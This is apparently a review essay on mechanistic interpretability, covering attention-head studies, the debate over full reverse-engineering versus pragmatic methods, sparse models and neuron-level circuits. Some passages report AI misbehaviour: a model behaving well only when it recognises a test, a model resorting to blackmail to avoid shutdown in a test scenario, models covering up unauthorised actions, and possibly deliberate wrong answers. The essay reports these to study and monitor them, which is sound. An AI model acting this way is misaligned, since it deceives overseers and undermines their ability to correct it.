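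The model also has two kinds of attention head that the case studies hadn't described. When it judges whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to the banana if the two fit, and "discordance" heads do so if they clash. The model doesn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Together, the features for yellow and banana raise the attention score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

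### Looking at heads across all kinds of text

A head's role on one prompt can be a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on a wide range of text and uses it to study four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The clearest parallel with earlier work is a "fuzzy" induction head. It matches sounds instead of tokens, but like an ordinary induction head, it copies the token that followed the earlier match. At the end of "gleam", for example, it attends to the line break that followed "dream", which helps the model predict another line break.

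An early attention head that researchers had studied for its role in measuring line width turned out to do three separate things. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the first. Its internal activity also falls into three clusters. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in one prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't been able to see from the individual examples.

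The head that chooses multiple-choice answers has a broader role, since none of the ordinary-text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the label in a classification task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general function, but they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, this head is a more general mover than any in the case studies.

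The fourth head attends less between things that belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. It does this because of its weights. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, that similarity becomes −0.47, while the similarity between countries and foreign cities is close to zero.

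This is a clear example of a head that avoids matching items. Name movers do the same when inhibition heads steer them away from a repeated name, but this head's avoidance is built into its own weights. Luger and colleagues don't know what the model uses it for. The behaviour was also hard to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which looked unrelated but carried information about Zambia that an earlier head had copied there. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

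These examples also show why attention is harder to break into features than MLPs are. One head can have several unrelated jobs. A job may also be spread across several heads, though Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of this in a real language model. Some jobs may be too complex to express as a match between two simple features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) approach this problem by dividing the space in which queries and keys are compared into small, interpretable parts, each of which may have more than one dimension.

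Researchers can now look for the same heads in other models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A useful first test would be to run the 185 sentences about cities through models from several families.

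## Whether hand-built case studies are still worth doing

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that full reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Both groups had produced some of the best-known circuit studies. Researchers who still want to explain circuits have meanwhile tried to make them smaller or to automate more of the work.

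### The costs and the returns

The main resource that hand-built case studies require is people's time. An online review of AI safety research estimates, in its entry *Reverse engineering*, that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering networks. Case studies account for only part of that, since the field also develops theory and new tools. Each study covers very little. The IOI circuit explains how one model from 2019 handles one kind of sentence, and even there the MLPs remain unexplained.

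Hand-built case studies have been most valuable as a source of new hypotheses. Researchers first noticed backup heads and copy suppression as oddities in the IOI circuit, then found related effects on ordinary text.

Case studies also supply test cases for automated methods. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen methods for finding circuits. They tested six on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but validated the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. So researchers still try new methods on IOI first, which makes the flaws in the original circuit more important. If they score a method against the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed, finding a real head missing from that list lowers the method's score.

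The case studies also trained researchers. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall and Bilal Chughtai worked on copy suppression, self-repair or factual recall before they co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post explaining why DeepMind's team was changing direction.

### DeepMind's turn to measurable problems

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a proxy task, meaning a task they can measure now that tracks progress on that problem. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to solving the real problem.

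The team thinks its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, went slowly for lack of such tasks. It judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a better score would let anyone do. The team learned more when it tested the prediction that a classifier built on a few of these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that it mostly didn't.

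Faithfulness scores have a similar weakness. A circuit that recovers 90% of a logit difference is better than one that recovers 80%, but it's hard to say what a developer could do with the first but not the second.

The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic, and Nanda also discusses it early in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. They needed to know what the direction did, but not which heads and neurons produced it.

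Nanda and colleagues think that near-complete explanations are still far off and that partial understanding has produced the useful results so far. They conclude that more researchers should work as they themselves now do, but they don't argue that reverse-engineering should stop.

### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued for the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's first reason is that understanding a model's mechanism can settle questions that observing its behaviour can't, such as whether the model is scheming against its developers. Gao compares this to fixing software, where print statements give a programmer a few facts per run, but a debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong.

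The second reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. If developers don't know why an alignment method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. An explanation makes it more likely that the method will carry over to new models, or at least that developers will get some warning before it fails.

Gao also disputes the idea that this kind of research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activity with whatever its written explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model gets. They can also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the explanation implies the swap won't matter. But Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests yet devised, so researchers have to use weaker tests. This leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but also means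 that no published circuit meets the standard Gao would like to reach.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand a model, because it has more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a researcher would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. That leaves researchers with plausible arguments instead of proofs. The commenter used to be more hopeful about such arguments, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make them hard in practice.

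In the IOI circuit, for example, someone who knew only about the name movers could reasonably but mistakenly argue that GPT-2 small would fail without them. Checking the other components one at a time might not reveal the mistake.

I find this convincing as an argument against guarantees.

This argument is much weaker against the comparison with a debugger, since programmers routinely fix bugs without proving that no others exist. The commenter also wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, and suspects that the two sides don't disagree much about what to do.

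Another commenter points out a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers train a model to show less of an internal sign of bad behaviour, the training may hide the sign and leave the behaviour. If they knew what caused the behaviour, they might be able to correct that cause. A third commenter, a mathematician, asks whether a model's behaviour could have a good explanation on every small region of its data but none that covers all of it. Wu and colleagues studied agreement prompts that split into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges, which suggests that this could happen even within one task.

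### Anthropic puts safety investigations first

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team earlier aimed to split a model into interpretable components and then describe how they interact, an aim that would fit most circuit studies. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also started to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

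One reason to keep doing hand-built case studies is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its outputs and written reasoning could miss some of how it reached an answer. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, including by trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the context influenced it.

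Neither reason implies that the circuit studies were mistaken. Investigating an incident is also a case study, since the goal is to find what caused one behaviour of one model. But the IOI researchers could choose a sentence that suited their methods, and an investigator can't. The behaviour may develop over a long transcript, with no obvious corrupted version and no single right token to measure.

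### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao's main evidence that circuits are getting simpler comes from weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to nearly every part of the residual stream. To make a weight-sparse one, researchers train a model from scratch and repeatedly set all but its largest weights to zero. Each neuron ends up with few enough connections for a person to follow.

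The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao reports that behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons in the sparse models, nearly 300 times fewer. A researcher can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The ratio exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because Wang and colleagues counted whole heads even if the task used only some of their channels, and the behaviours differ.

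The sparse circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over IOI-like prompts. Those averages still contain whatever the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name should come next. Gao's team used averages over all the training text, which removes that information too, so the circuit has to supply it.

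However, these are new models, and nobody has shown that existing ones work the same way. Gao accepts that the approach can't scale to the most capable models, but guesses that researchers could extend it to explain parts of existing ones. They might tie a sparse model's representations to those of an existing model on a narrow range of text, or make only part of a network sparse. Gao also hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, whose recurring motifs could make a GPT-2 easier to explain.

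That hope depends on whether sparsity changes the motifs. A model with few connections may not develop backup heads or heads that oppose the right answer. That would make it easier to understand, but a worse guide to models that have such heads. Sparse training also doesn't seem to solve every problem with circuits. Wu and colleagues found that it didn't lead small code models to use one circuit for all wordings. Gao adds that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits.

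### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from the existing model's MLP neurons. Most researchers had expected such circuits to be too large to use, so they trained sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which only approximate the model.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence. For each kind, the researchers searched for a circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of an MLP's output vector as a neuron, although each coordinate mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

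A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with sparse autoencoders. Llama's neurons use the function

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

For x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output, x × σ(x), is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the slope of the curve there, 1.09, gives 2.18, which is too high. Relevance patching (RelP), one of the methods Li and Subramani used, holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, so its estimate is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, exactly the output. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while the method it replaced used ten.

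Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. When they ablated this circuit and kept everything else, the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb form. This suggests that backup neurons matter little on these sentences.

The searches also worked without corrupted partner sentences, although the researchers still tested the resulting circuits on pairs built from templates. An extra adverb disrupted Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, so these circuits could be just as fragile. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do, so it would miss a neuron that does the job of an inhibition head.

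In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. So researchers can get much the same result without a transcoder.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, claimed much more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were interpretable all along. Many researchers had believed in superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no last-layer neuron made sense. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data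 the same, and 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. Neurons in recent models multiply a gate by a second number, and when the gate is open the product can have either sign, so a neuron can add a vector to the residual stream on some inputs and the opposite vector on others.

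These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single neuron expanding to related patterns, but someone who looked only at its final state might call it a mixture. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against reading the score too precisely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

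They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that Pythia adds up partial answers.

If neurons are this interpretable, case studies should take less work, because researchers won't have to train a second network first. But labelling individual neurons doesn't explain how they work together, as the dispute over arithmetic neurons shows.

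### Automated searches and AI agents

CircuitKIT covers the whole process of finding a circuit, testing it and using it to change a model, and it takes four lines of code to get an evaluated circuit. Writing the prompts takes more effort, since most search methods need a corrupted version of each one. Seth and colleagues think this requirement has largely confined circuit searches to a few standard tasks. Their library can build the corrupted versions from a user's own data. It also includes two well-tested methods that need only the original prompts, one of which learns how much of each component to keep while preserving performance on the task.

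The library runs six different checks on a circuit because a single score can mislead. For example, changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of two search methods. Benchmarks such as MIB and InterpBench make comparisons easier by fixing the tasks. But with all these tools, people still have to interpret the components.

AI agents have started to do that part. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in words. The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, to see whether its role changes with context. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

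- A model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and put back the activity its description predicted, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.
- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

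The first test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's topic. The second is more impressive and is close to one of the tests Gao recommends, though it covers only strong activations. That restriction may not be serious, because ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert MLPs raised its loss by only 2.9%.

Predicting which part of a model causes a certain answer is harder. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Opus had to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. The researchers scored its rankings from 0, if the right feature always came first, to 1, if it always came last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

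| What Opus saw about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A score of 0.355 in a group of four means that the right feature ranked slightly below second place on average, while guessing would rank it midway between second and third. The information about connections helped, but ten groups is a small sample and the best result is still poor.

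Two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote it show why connections matter. One connects mostly to features for the number codes that represent colours in software, and the other to features for naming colours. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, only inhibiting the colour-naming feature changed its answer. Inhibiting the colour-code feature changed the answer when the model was asked for the code for green.

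### What automated searches would have missed

Some lessons about circuits could hardly have come from work done by hand. Wu and colleagues compared separate circuits for 1,000 agreement prompts, more than anyone would draw by hand. Li and Subramani needed automated searches to find that circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily, and the studies of circuits over the course of training needed them too.

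A person first had to work out what mover heads do. An automated search on the IOI task can identify head 9.9 as important, but it can't show that the head copies names. Once Wang and colleagues had devised a test for copying, a program could run it on any head, and other researchers later used such tests to classify heads across training checkpoints.

Backup heads and copy suppression are the discoveries a search was least likely to make. EAP-IG on the intact model was only slightly better than chance at picking out the backup name movers. A search that rewards faithfulness is also unlikely to keep heads that work against the right answer. Even a search that listed head 10.7 couldn't have revealed the head's main function, which became clear only on ordinary text. In both cases, somebody noticed a strange result and followed it up.

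An agent might do that too. GPT-5's mistake about the inhibition heads isn't encouraging, but newer models may well do better. IOI is a poor test of this ability because published papers describe its heads in detail, and a model may have been trained on them. A better test would be to give agents a model and a behaviour that nobody has analysed, and see whether they notice something as unexpected as a backup head.

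### Whether circuits have affected deployed models

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepMind's leading example of useful interpretability, needed a direction but no circuit. Anthropic's May 2026 work came closer to using one. Researchers looked for features that might cause Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, in a fictional scenario that the model usually recognises as a test. They had several candidates related to desperation. Most connected to features for discussing desperation, and only one connected to features that suggested acting on it. Of the candidates, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

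The researchers say this kind of analysis helps them decide what to monitor. It uses the idea from circuit studies that a component's role depends on what later components do with its output, but it maps far less than a full circuit.

The closest thing to a traditional case study is a November 2025 investigation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, also at Anthropic. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

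Some attention heads normally find the correct option so that the model can give its letter. With the added sentence, refusal features in these heads' queries interact with harm features in the keys, which lowers the heads' attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is a closer parallel to the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small than the attribution graphs had provided, because those heads also work by changing the queries of mover heads.

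It is a good explanation of a safety-relevant behaviour in a model that people were using. Using it to change how Anthropic trains or checks its models would be a further step. Companies don't publish everything they do internally, so the lack of a prominent example is only weak evidence that hand-built circuits have never led to such a change.

### What would make a new case study informative

Finding another circuit in GPT-2 small for a sentence chosen for convenience would probably add little, except as a test of a new method. A case study is more likely to be worth the effort if it explains something people need to know and can't learn from the model's behaviour alone.

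The questions about harmful intent are a good starting point. An accuracy of 48.1% on two options could mean that the model loses track of the answer and more or less guesses every time, or that it deliberately picks the wrong option on about half of the questions and answers the rest correctly. Testing with four options could help distinguish these explanations, because guessing would give about 25%, while deliberate errors on half of the questions would still give about 50%. The circuit could then help explain whichever pattern appears.

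Researchers should write down what their explanation predicts before they intervene. If the refusal feature works only by turning attention away from the correct option, restoring that attention should restore the right answer even while the feature stays active. The same heads should also matter less when the model has to write out an answer that isn't in the prompt. A wrong explanation is less likely to pass tests like these by chance than to get a good faithfulness score. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test when they used the IOI circuit to repair the model's performance on the Colored Objects task.

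The study would also need prompts that the researchers didn't write, at least one newer model, and a second search after ablating the main heads, in case there are backup heads. It should also compare the circuit with a simpler method, such as a classifier on the model's activations. If the classifier detects withheld answers just as reliably, a monitoring team can use that, and finding the circuit is worth the effort only if it explains cases where the classifier fails. Running an AI agent on the same problem, without access to the researchers' notes, would show how much of the explanation still takes a person to find.
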